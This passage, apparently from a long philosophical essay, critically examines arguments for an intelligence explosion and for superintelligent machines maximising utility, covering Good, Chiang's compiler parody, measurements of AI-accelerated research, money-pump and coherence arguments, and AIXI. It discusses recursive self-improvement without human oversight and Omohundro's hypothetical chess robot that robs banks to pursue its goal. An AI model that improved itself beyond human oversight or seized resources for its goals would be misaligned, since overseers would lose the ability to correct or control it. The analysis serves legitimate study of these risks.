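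Chiang's other main example is a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. Suppose a programmer has a slow compiler that also produces slow programs. She writes the code for a better one and translates it with the old compiler. The result produces fast programs, but it is still slow itself, because the old compiler made it. So she has it translate its own code, which gives her a fast compiler that produces fast programs. The compiler has improved itself, but if she has the new version translate the same code again, she gets an identical copy.

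This works as a parody of Good's argument, because a compiler can make a better version of itself, but that version plainly won't make a better one still. A defender of Good can reply that the compiler stops improving because all its ideas about speed are in the programmer's code, which never changes, whereas an intelligent machine would have new ideas. That is a real difference, but the improvements will still shrink if new ideas become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them. Good's defender therefore also needs the proportionality thesis, or something like it, to answer the parody.

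Chiang also forecast that people were a long way from creating even one human-equivalent AI, and that humans would drive technological progress for the foreseeable future. He doubted that anyone could do much to optimise a program for generality, because the successful AI programs he knew of had narrow jobs such as choosing chess moves or answering *Jeopardy!* clues. These forecasts have aged badly. Companies now sell general-purpose models that can write software and discuss almost any subject, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next version of those systems. Chiang's logical objection does not depend on the forecasts. He claimed only that Good's argument did not justify expecting an explosion, not that he had proved one impossible.

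### Superintelligence and superpowers

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a more basic objection, that "superintelligence" does not describe a single real phenomenon. In a 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published on Aaronson's blog as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker compares the term with "superpower". Anyone can define a superpower as flight, X-ray vision, great strength and so on, and would recognise Superman on meeting him. It doesn't follow that some advanced physiology provides all these abilities, or that athletes could get them by taking enough steroids. We have machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, but each uses its own technology.

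Pinker accepts that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence. But he compares general intelligence to an overall score in the pentathlon. Better swimmers may also tend to be better fencers, though that correlation doesn't explain how bodies work or how to build a "superathlete".

Aaronson answered that Pinker had confused whether superintelligence is a coherent concept with whether it is physically possible. He calls a concept coherent if we could recognise an example of it. A perpetual motion machine is coherent, though physics presumably rules it out, while a square circle is not. Superintelligence is coherent too, since we could recognise a machine whose understanding exceeded John von Neumann's by as much as his exceeded an average person's. Aaronson also saw no reason why such a machine shouldn't be physically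 possible. The human brain had to fit through the birth canal and run on very little energy, and it did not evolve to do algebraic number theory, so it would be surprising if it were close to the best that physics allows.

Aaronson has the stronger argument. One system can have many abilities even if those abilities have no single underlying cause. He pointed out that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have asked why anyone would expect one device to play music, send messages and do difficult calculations, and computers do all of these.

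The blogger Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the argument requires only an ordinary, slightly vague concept of intelligence, similar to the concept of strength. He was replying to critics who had accused people worried about superintelligence of being Platonists, who treat intelligence as a pure essence that minds contain in different amounts. Different measures of strength correlate, so it is useful to call one person stronger than another, and this does not commit anyone to an essence of strength. Chalmers's version with G requires even less, because it refers only to particular abilities.

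These replies make the possibility premise plausible for a superintelligence, but not for Good's machine if we read his definition literally. A careful adult never loses at noughts and crosses, so no machine can "far surpass" people at it. Defining a superintelligence by its performance on almost every cognitive task avoids this problem, but step 3 then no longer follows automatically, because designing machines could be one of the exceptions.

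The replies do not establish an explosion either. One of Alexander's readers objected that he had shown only that intelligence could increase. Another answered that the rate at which AI improves will probably be proportional to the intelligence that is working on it. If I is intelligence, t is time and k is a constant:

dI/dt = kI, so I(t) = I(0) × eᵏᵗ

Growth would then be exponential. But a third reader, who had worked in drug development, recalled that discoveries there had nearly stopped even as techniques improved. Intelligence can be useful in a field without producing proportional progress.

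### How much AI contributes to AI research

The AI theorist Yudkowsky has recast Good's claim as an open problem about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning the use of intelligence to produce more intelligence. Researchers have begun to collect evidence on this empirical question.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in December 2026 that a large part of the recent growth in AI's abilities had come from better algorithms, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Looking for better algorithms is intellectual work, so a machine could in principle do it and improve AI without waiting for more chips. Computing power still matters because researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work.

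Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News's *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself, but outsiders cannot properly check this figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

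Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is below 50%. He uses a model in which progress depends on both research labour L, whether human or AI, and the computing power C available for experiments:

progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

In this model, doubling the labour without adding computing power increases progress by only about 46%. Tadepalli reasons that a company whose researchers became more productive would also buy more computing power for their experiments, and that this must explain some of the acceleration.

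Another explanation gives AI agents even less credit for speeding up research. The research group Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best models began to improve almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time companies started training models to reason at length before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that this acceleration was at OpenAI and that Anthropic had a similar one in late 2025. He suggests that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training, only later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents doing research, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

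Even if AI caused most of the acceleration, it would not follow that the process could sustain itself. Many models of an intelligence explosion depend on a number, r, which Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains how to estimate:

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of inputs to AI research)

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better algorithms then provide more or better AI researchers, who look for still better algorithms. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last and progress explodes, whereas below 1 each doubling takes longer and progress slows. The number r plays the same role in the argument as Chalmers's proportionality thesis, but people can try to measure it.

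Measuring r is difficult because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In Davidson's invented example, one technique makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and large runs 4 times as efficient. A company that discovers the technique and then buys far more chips will measure the larger gain, although its original chips would have given it only the smaller one. This makes r look too high. Davidson guesses that the error is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, but he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

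Real machines now help to design their successors, which was not true in 1965 or 2021, so the claim has partly crossed the instantiation gap. But people still direct the work, and nobody has shown that r would stay above 1 if they stopped.

### From "could" to "would"

Good's conclusion also requires machines to use their abilities. Chalmers uses the term "defeater" for anything that prevents a system from using its ability to create intelligent systems. Wars and energy shortages are examples, but he thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. People might decide not to build such machines, or might build machines that don't want to create successors. A machine might also be intelligent enough to realise that a successor would not be in its interests.

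A perfectly rational agent improves itself only when it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks and the time and resources required. A chess robot that already expects to win every game has little reason to spend a year redesigning itself. Omohundro expected rational machines to redesign themselves because they would then be better at achieving their goals, but this robot would gain little. Good's argument holds only if the machine has a goal that more intelligence would continue to serve, and the definition of rationality does not provide one.

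A believer in the explosion might reply that one machine that greatly valued creating better machines would be enough. Chalmers thinks this may be right if that machine comes first. If it comes later, other machines might be able to restrain it. People may intervene too. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, because nobody is yet sure how to give AI systems the right goals. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have discussed capability limits that companies would agree not to cross until they could better understand and monitor what their models do.

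## It would maximise expected utility

Omohundro's chess robot robs banks because it maximises expected utility, and many other predictions about superintelligence begin with the same assumption. Defenders of this assumption argue that any sufficiently capable machine will behave as if it had a utility function, because a machine that chose in any other way would sometimes throw away things it values. They do not usually expect engineers to write the function into the machine.

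This is the coherence argument. It relies on the idea of a dominated strategy, which is a plan that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Buying a ticket for $10 when an identical one is free is a dominated strategy for anyone who cares about money. The argument runs as follows:

1. If no utility function fits an agent's preferences, there are situations in which the agent will pursue a dominated strategy.
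2. A superintelligence will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So some utility function fits a superintelligence's preferences, and it will behave as if it maximises expected utility.

Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in 2007, and Yudkowsky developed it. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Bales (2023) points out that we can predict a machine's behaviour if it acts as if it maximises expected utility, whether or not it calculates expected utilities.

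### The dean's three contracts

Gustafsson shows how inconsistent preferences can lead to a loss with a story set in 1955. A university has offered a man a job, and three contracts lie on the dean's desk:

- A: full professor, $5,000
- B: associate professor, $5,500
- C: assistant professor, $6,000

The man prefers A to B, and B to C, because in each case the extra prestige is worth a slightly lower salary. But he prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. He starts with A. The dean offers him C for a $20 bribe, then B for another $20, then A for another $20. He likes each new contract better than the one he has, so he pays every time. He ends up with the contract he started with and $60 less. If the dean kept going, the bribes would exceed a year's salary after 84 rounds. Philosophers call this a money pump.

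A man who knew all three offers in advance could avoid the trap. He would see that if he accepted B, he would then pay to trade it for A, and end up with his original contract and $60 less. He would rather keep C, so he would stop after the first trade, having paid $20 for a contract he prefers to A.

Gustafsson therefore designed a version that works on people who plan ahead. The dean announces that he will make up to three offers, and that accepting any of them ends the meeting. The man can first pay $20 to keep A. If he refuses, he is offered a free swap of A for B, and if he refuses that too, a free swap of A for C. He reasons backwards from the last offer. He would accept C, because he prefers it to A. Refusing B would therefore get him C, and he prefers B, so he would accept B. Refusing to pay would therefore get him B, and he prefers A to B even after paying $20. So he pays $20 to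 keep a contract he could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

Gustafsson concludes that cyclic preferences are irrational. He does not claim that anyone is likely to meet such a dean, but he thinks people's rationality should not depend on being lucky enough to avoid one.

The axioms of expected utility theory rule out much more than cycles, so the coherence argument needs a money pump for each axiom. Gustafsson offers one each for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a risk of some terrible outcome, however small the risk. The penny does buy a lower risk, so the agent has not accepted a certain loss, though its behaviour may be strange. Bales concludes that nobody has shown that every agent without a utility function is exploitable. He adds that a machine built to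 promote wellbeing might violate continuity in this way if it treated the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

### What the theorems assume

Supporters of the coherence argument have often said that mathematical theorems prove its first step. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that none of the theorems they cited does so. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's do not concern losses, whether of money or anything else. "Dutch book" arguments, in which a bookmaker profits from inconsistent probabilities, do concern losses, but they restrict only what an agent believes, not what it prefers.

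The complete class theorem comes closest. A policy specifies what an agent does in response to everything it might observe. Roughly, the theorem shows that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of nonzero probabilities to every possible circumstance. The proof represents each policy as a list of numbers measuring how well it does in each circumstance. These numbers are available only if the agent can rank all the outcomes. The theorem therefore assumes completeness and transitivity, which are two of the things the coherence argument is meant to establish.

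Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* uses pizza to explain why numbers cannot represent incomplete preferences. Suppose a diner prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If having no preference meant assigning equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni. Pepperoni and mushroom would then have equal utility, although the diner prefers pepperoni.

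The diner has a preference gap, which is different from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

### An agent that remembers what it turned down

An agent with preference gaps seems easy to exploit. Suppose it owns the egg, and a trader offers to swap it for the album. The trader then offers to swap back for a dollar. The agent has no preference between the options in either trade, so it might accept both and end up with the egg and a dollar less.

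Thornley's agent avoids this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it turned down earlier. If it has given up the egg, it will not accept the egg minus a dollar, so it keeps the album. This never requires it to act against its preferences, because it does not prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album. Thornley assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Given this, the policy protects the agent from every money pump that exploits the gaps in its preferences. But no utility function over the egg, the album and the money fits those preferences, so the agent is a counterexample to the first step of the coherence argument.

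Yudkowsky replied that he could easily supply what the complete class theorem lacked. He argued that if an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, he can charge it a penny for each trade around the circle, so its preferences should be transitive. If the agent cannot compare two goods, he can swap them in whichever direction helps him build a money pump, and the agent will have no reason to object.

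Thornley answered that the penny trades rule out only cycles, and that an agent can lack cycles without having transitive preferences. For example, it might prefer A to B and B to C but have a gap between A and C. Another commenter suggested that this agent could be exploited, because it might choose C over A, then pay a penny to trade C for B and another to trade B for A. Thornley replied that an agent that saw these trades coming would choose A at the start. An agent that remembers what it has turned down does have a reason to object to the swaps.

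Yudkowsky also asked for an example of something that powerfully steers the future, does not look like a maximiser and avoids dominated strategies. He thought it would be no use to point out that the theorem does not apply to a rock. Thornley said that people could imagine the agent with the gap to be as powerful as they liked. This refutes a claim about all possible agents, but it does not show that such an agent is likely. Thornley accepts that powerful machines might be maximisers for other reasons, and that machines with incomplete preferences could still be dangerous.

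Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves more generally that an agent with preference gaps can choose in a way that never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it does not know what will happen. One worry is that an agent that keeps track of the options it has refused will gradually fill its gaps and end up behaving like a maximiser. Petersen responds with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule has set off towards the water, we can predict where it will go, but it could just as well have set off towards the hay. Some gaps may close when an agent meets options it had never thought of, but Petersen proves that others will always remain.

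### Gustafsson's defence of completeness

Gustafsson thinks rationality requires complete preferences, and his argument rules out the kind of memory that Thornley's agent relies on. He holds that a rational choice depends only on the options still open. Once the agent has given up the egg, the egg is a sunk cost, so the agent could choose the egg minus a dollar over the album without being irrational. An agent that foresees this should be cautious and refuse to give up the egg.

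Gustafsson then shows how to exploit the caution. Suppose the agent owns the egg and a trader will make up to four offers, stopping as soon as the agent accepts one:

1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

The agent has no preference between the egg and the album minus a dollar, so it might accept the last offer. Refusing the free swap could therefore cost it a dollar, and could not lead to anything it prefers to the album, so a cautious agent would accept the swap. Refusing to pay $2 would then leave it with the album. Since it has no preference between the album and the egg minus $2, it might pay the $2. Refusing to pay $1 could therefore cost it an extra dollar, and could not lead to anything it prefers to the egg minus $1. So the cautious agent pays $1 to keep an egg it already owns.

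This argument works only if a rational agent must ignore what it has turned down, and philosophers can reasonably disagree about that. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality does not require complete preferences. If the aim is to predict what a machine will do, a simpler answer is that engineers can build one that records the offers it refuses. Thornley's agent could refuse all four of the trader's offers. Having turned down the album when it was free, it would not pay a dollar for it later, so it would keep the egg and its money. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does work when the aim is only to model behaviour, but he leaves the question open.

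### Why a capable machine might stay exploitable

The coherence argument also assumes that a superintelligence will never pursue a dominated strategy. Bales considers a similar claim about machines that are about as capable as humans. The reasoning is that developers will work hard to make such machines competent, discard the less competent ones, and use AI to help improve the rest. If being exploitable makes a machine less competent, this process should remove exploitability.

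Bales replies that competition has not removed inconsistent preferences from companies. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company's board and decide by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's preferences can be consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies still use majority votes, presumably because rivals rarely manage to exploit this inconsistency or because voting has other advantages. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, perhaps because more complicated preferences are harder to keep consistent.

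Consistency also gives a machine little protection, because it helps only against someone who knows the machine's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the goods to trade. That person could instead lie to the machine, or use better information to beat it on the stock market. Developers might protect the machine more by teaching it about finance than by removing its last few inconsistencies.

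Perfect consistency can even be bad by the machine's own standards. Suppose a machine prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a successor with transitive preferences. The successor has to lack at least one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C. It would then pay to replace C with A, even though the original machine prefers C to A.

Exact maximisation also takes too much computation in any realistic setting, so the possibility premise is plausible only for machines that approximate a maximiser, or that maximise over a much cruder picture of the world. Bales accepts a weaker claim, that development will push machines towards approximating agents that nobody can exploit, especially in situations that arise often or where exploitation is a serious risk. If so, the coherence argument would partly close the instantiation gap. How closely existing models approximate such agents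 has to be measured.

### Every behaviour maximises some utility function

Even if the coherence argument succeeded, its conclusion might not predict anything. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, explains how to find a utility function for any agent whatsoever. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let a be an action the agent could take next. Then define:

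U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent gets 1 at every moment, and no other behaviour could get more, so it maximises U. This is true of any robot, whether it lies twitching on the floor or robs banks.

The construction works because it attaches utility to whole histories instead of to things like money or contracts. Bales uses the same method to explain away a money pump. An agent starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to swap the carrot for an apple. It ends up with an apple again and three fewer pennies. But it may want a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, in which case its preferences are consistent and the trades were worth the money. People often have preferences like this. As Grace (2021) observes, an airline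 has not exploited someone who pays to fly to Paris and later pays to fly home.

Thornley's agent also maximises a function of Shah's kind, although no utility function over just the egg, the album and the money fits its preferences. So whether an agent counts as a maximiser depends on what its utility function is allowed to range over. Step 3 of the coherence argument is trivial if utility can attach to whole histories, because it is then true of every agent, including the twitching robot. If utility can attach only to certain results, such as the number of chess games won, step 3 rules out a lot of behaviour, but the argument then needs the further premise that a superintelligence cares only about results of that kind. The argument fails the triviality test in the same way as the one about the perfect chess player.

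The argument also applies to a rock, which never pursues a dominated strategy. A utility function that gives every outcome the same value fits the rock's preferences, but this does not imply that rocks acquire resources. A defender can answer that a superintelligence, unlike a rock, has preferences about the state of the world. That is probably true of many machines people might build, but it does not follow from coherence.

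Gustafsson restricts which outcomes can differ in utility. He treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. For example, he thinks a rational person must be indifferent between having contract A and having contract A after missing a chance to keep it for less. This rule stops people from excusing every loss by inventing a new preference. But it only limits what a rational agent may care about, so someone could still build a machine whose utility function favours twitching.

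Yudkowsky answers that training would eliminate preferences for odd histories. In reinforcement learning, developers score a system's behaviour and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If the score depends on later results, a system that trades in circles scores badly. Yudkowsky thinks that natural selection has done something similar to animals, which mostly behave in daily life as if they ranked their desires. This is a good reason to expect many trained systems to care about results, but it depends on facts about training, and Shah objected only that the theorems do not provide such a reason. Shah also thinks that people are likely to build machines that pursue goals.

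Bales suggests two ways to learn more about a machine's utility function. Researchers could study the systems that current training methods produce, or they could argue that successful agents tend to have simple utility functions. A simple function might assign 1 to each game of chess won, with no limit on where or when the games are played or how many count. It would be much easier to argue that a machine with that function would want resources. But most of the prediction would then come from what the machine wanted, and Bales wonders whether expected utility theory would still add much.

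### Pressure towards coherence

Grace, writing for the research group AI Impacts, agrees with Shah that any behaviour could be coherent but thinks it matters more which behaviour is likely. Incoherence might make a machine likely to change, even if no theorem implies that it must.

She also argues that we cannot tell whether an agent is coherent from its outward behaviour alone. Imagine two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their disagreement. Similarly, a twitching robot might want to twitch, or it might twitch because its preferences conflict. If they conflict, and the robot can notice and correct this, its behaviour will probably change.

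AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also by Grace, lists several conditions that must hold before an agent will reform itself in this way. The agent has to be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences. The likely losses have to be large enough to be worth the trouble. The agent also has to respond to them by becoming more consistent, rather than by deciding that losing money is good. Owners can also push an agent to become more consistent. If a woman refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and her AI assistant then buys her one for $15 because it is Tuesday, she has a reason to get the assistant fixed.

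Grace expects this pressure to make agents pursue goals more effectively. Suppose an agent values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue balls, depending on the occasion. If it becomes consistent, it will probably settle on about twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting to ride a dolphin, or to want one exact sequence of trades. Once consistent, it will waste less and get more of what it already wanted, as a company would if it stopped rotating between three chief executives with different plans.

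This is a hypothesis about causes, so Shah's construction does not refute it, but it needs evidence. Nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Grace notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years, though she adds that computers have quickly learned things that took evolution far longer. The hypothesis also applies only to machines that have something like preferences inside them. We can ask each person in a couple in a car what they want, but researchers may have to infer a machine's preferences from its behaviour, and any behaviour fits some consistent set of preferences.

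Even strong pressure might not produce a maximiser, because the pressure comes from losses and an agent like Thornley's loses nothing by keeping the gaps in its preferences. Developers may also want these gaps. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* describes agents designed to be willing to be switched off. They have preferences among short futures and among long ones, but none between a short future and a long one. No utility function fits these preferences, so a highly capable machine that had them and avoided dominated strategies would be a counterexample to the coherence argument.

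## It would act as AIXI does, the most complete definition of an ideal agent

Expected utility theory leaves open what an agent believes and what it wants, so it predicts little by itself. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to supply the beliefs. His agent, AIXI, considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives simpler environments more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) argued that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) still treats it as the best-understood upper limit on machine intelligence. If machines approach this limit as they improve, a superintelligence should act much as AIXI would.

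### How AIXI chooses

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action, then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. In chess the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 the rest of the time. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a one-line rule for the action in cycle k:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

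The last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The symbols have these meanings:

- a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards. The subscript k marks the current cycle, and m marks the last cycle of AIXI's life.
- q is a program that simulates an environment, and U is a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can run any program. Given AIXI's actions, U runs q and prints the observations and rewards that follow.
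- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the program's weight. Each extra bit halves the weight.
- Σ adds up the possible results of an action, and max picks the best action. They alternate because AIXI will see the result of each action before choosing the next.
- arg max means the action for which everything to its right is highest.

Suppose AIXI has two buttons to press and only three programs to consider:

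| Program | Length | Weight | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Left-only | 2 bits | 1/4 | 6 | 0 |
| Jackpot | 3 bits | 1/8 | 6 | 15 |

AIXI has pressed left once and received 6 points. This rules out Broken. Left-only has twice the weight of Jackpot, so their probabilities are now 2/3 and 1/3. If AIXI has one press remaining, left is worth 6 points and right is worth (2/3 × 0) + (1/3 × 15) = 5, so it presses left.

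With two presses remaining, pressing left twice earns 12 points. If AIXI presses right first, it has a 1/3 chance of getting 15 points twice, and a 2/3 chance of getting nothing and then going back to the left button for 6. The expected total is (1/3 × 30) + (2/3 × 6) = 14 points, so AIXI presses right. It experiments because what it learns can earn it more points later, so nobody has to program curiosity separately.

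The experiment may fail. If Left-only is the true environment, AIXI gets 6 points from its two presses, while an agent that always presses left gets 12. As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI is optimal only in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as essentially this weighted average, so by their definition, trivially, no agent is more intelligent than AIXI.

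The weights do not follow from rationality alone. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) also base their derivation on computability, indifference and time consistency. An agent could satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and still think Jackpot more likely than Left-only.

### No physical machine is AIXI

Applying AIXI's formula requires knowing what every program would print. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify all of them. So no computer can calculate AIXI's choices, however fast it is.

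Hutter described AIXI as "limit-computable", which means that a program could keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, though nobody would know when it had. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that AIXI is not limit-computable as Hutter had defined it for an endless future. One difficulty is that two actions may be exactly equally good, and finding out whether they are tied may take forever. They obtained a limit-computable version by changing how the agent values an endless future and letting it accept any action within a small margin of the best. They think an ideal agent has to be at least limit-computable to guide research, a requirement that is a computational form of Leibniz's possibility premise. The modified agent meets this requirement, but it could not be used in practice because nobody would know when the program had reached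 the right answer.

Researchers have also built programs that approximate AIXI. The most powerful one that Hutter described in 2012, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the set of all programs with a much smaller family of models from data compression, and it samples possible futures instead of examining them all. It learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules. Like AIXI, it weighs hypotheses, updates them on evidence and plans ahead. But it can learn only patterns that its family of models can represent, so AIXI's guarantee about every computable environment does not cover it.

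An agent can even score almost as well as AIXI without using its method. Leike and Hutter, in a second paper from 2015, imagine an agent that looks up AIXI's first actions in a table and can then do anything at all, such as press the same button forever. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, a table of 460 actions is enough to bring the agent within 0.01 of AIXI's score on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody could work out what to write in the table, but the example shows that nearly ideal performance does not guarantee nearly ideal behaviour.

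Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict internet text can count as a limited approximation of how AIXI predicts. Adding explicit planning would bring the model closer to AIXI. They call such arguments incomplete and inconclusive, and compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not immediately provide a recipe for a modern engine.

### An agent outside its own world

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him. AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI. It can expect an action to end its rewards, but not to change how it chooses.

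AIXI is a poor guide to how machines would treat changes to themselves. Its formula already assumes that it will choose the best action in every later cycle, which leaves nothing to improve. Hutter nevertheless thought that AIXI would probably improve itself, because this would increase its reward.

Researchers have tried to make the agent part of its world. In the simplest approach, which Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI, the agent predicts its own actions by the same rules as its observations. They found that even when the reward always equals the last action, 0 or 1, some sequences of actions keep joint AIXI from ever settling on the right prediction, although they do not know whether it would ever choose those sequences. Rescaling its probabilities so that they add up to 1 solves the problem in every deterministic environment.

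A more powerful approach uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. Such questions can seem paradoxical, because a program could ask whether it will print 1 and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids contradiction by randomly answering yes half the time, so the program prints 1 half the time. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) used reflective oracles to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proved a related result about prediction alone. A predictor with such an oracle can learn that every second digit repeats the one before, even if no program could generate the remaining digits.

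The objection that an ideal agent cannot belong to the world it models applies only partly to these agents. But they still have unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement.

Treating the agent as part of its world can also change its behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent that treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. It would therefore cooperate with an identical copy in a game where, under classical theory, both should betray each other.

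### The dogmatic prior

Even if someone could run AIXI, its behaviour would depend on the choice of universal machine U, which the definition leaves open, although Hutter called AIXI "completely and essentially uniquely defined". Universal machines are like programming languages, and a program that is short in one may be long in another. In the button example, a different machine might need 2 bits for Jackpot and 3 for Left-only. Their probabilities would then swap, the right button would be worth 10 points, and AIXI would press it even with one press remaining.

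The choice of U matters less for prediction. A predictor sees what happens whatever it guessed, so a bad choice of U causes only a limited number of extra errors. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, and it may never take the action that would correct its mistake.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how serious this can be. A prior is the set of weights an agent gives to environments before it has any evidence. They constructed a "dogmatic prior" as follows, with rewards between 0 and 1:

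1. Choose any policy that a computer could follow, such as always pressing the left button.
2. Define a punishing environment. It behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy, but pays 0 forever once the agent deviates.
3. Give the punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number.

If ε is 0.01, AIXI assigns about 99% probability to losing all future reward if it deviates. Deviating is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099. AIXI keeps pressing left as long as it expects this to bring an average reward above 0.01. Experience never changes the probability it assigns to punishment, because the punishing environment and the usual mixture make identical predictions for an agent that never deviates.

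Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns 1 point for each binary digit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI stick to a policy that gets only every third digit right, because AIXI expects to be punished later if it deviates. Guessing at random would get half right. The prior doesn't have this effect if AIXI considers only the next reward, since later punishment then doesn't affect its choices.

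The dogmatic prior allows a successful parody of many arguments from AIXI. If someone argues that a superintelligence will acquire resources because AIXI would, a critic can choose a prior under which AIXI sits still instead, provided that sitting still earns a little reward.

Leike and Hutter agree that their choices of U are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One proposal is to require that U and a standard machine can each run the other's programs with only a short translator. This depends on which machine people choose as the standard. It also doesn't exclude dogmatic priors, because with ε at 0.01 the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to run programs written for the original machine. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) still warns that the choice of prior can substantially affect behaviour. Genewein and colleagues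 suggest training an approximate version on as much interesting data as possible. This is sensible, but the agent's behaviour would then depend on its training data as well as on the definition.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

A defender of AIXI might appeal to Pareto optimality, which does not depend on the prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal whatever its prior. Leike and Hutter later proved that every other policy is also Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

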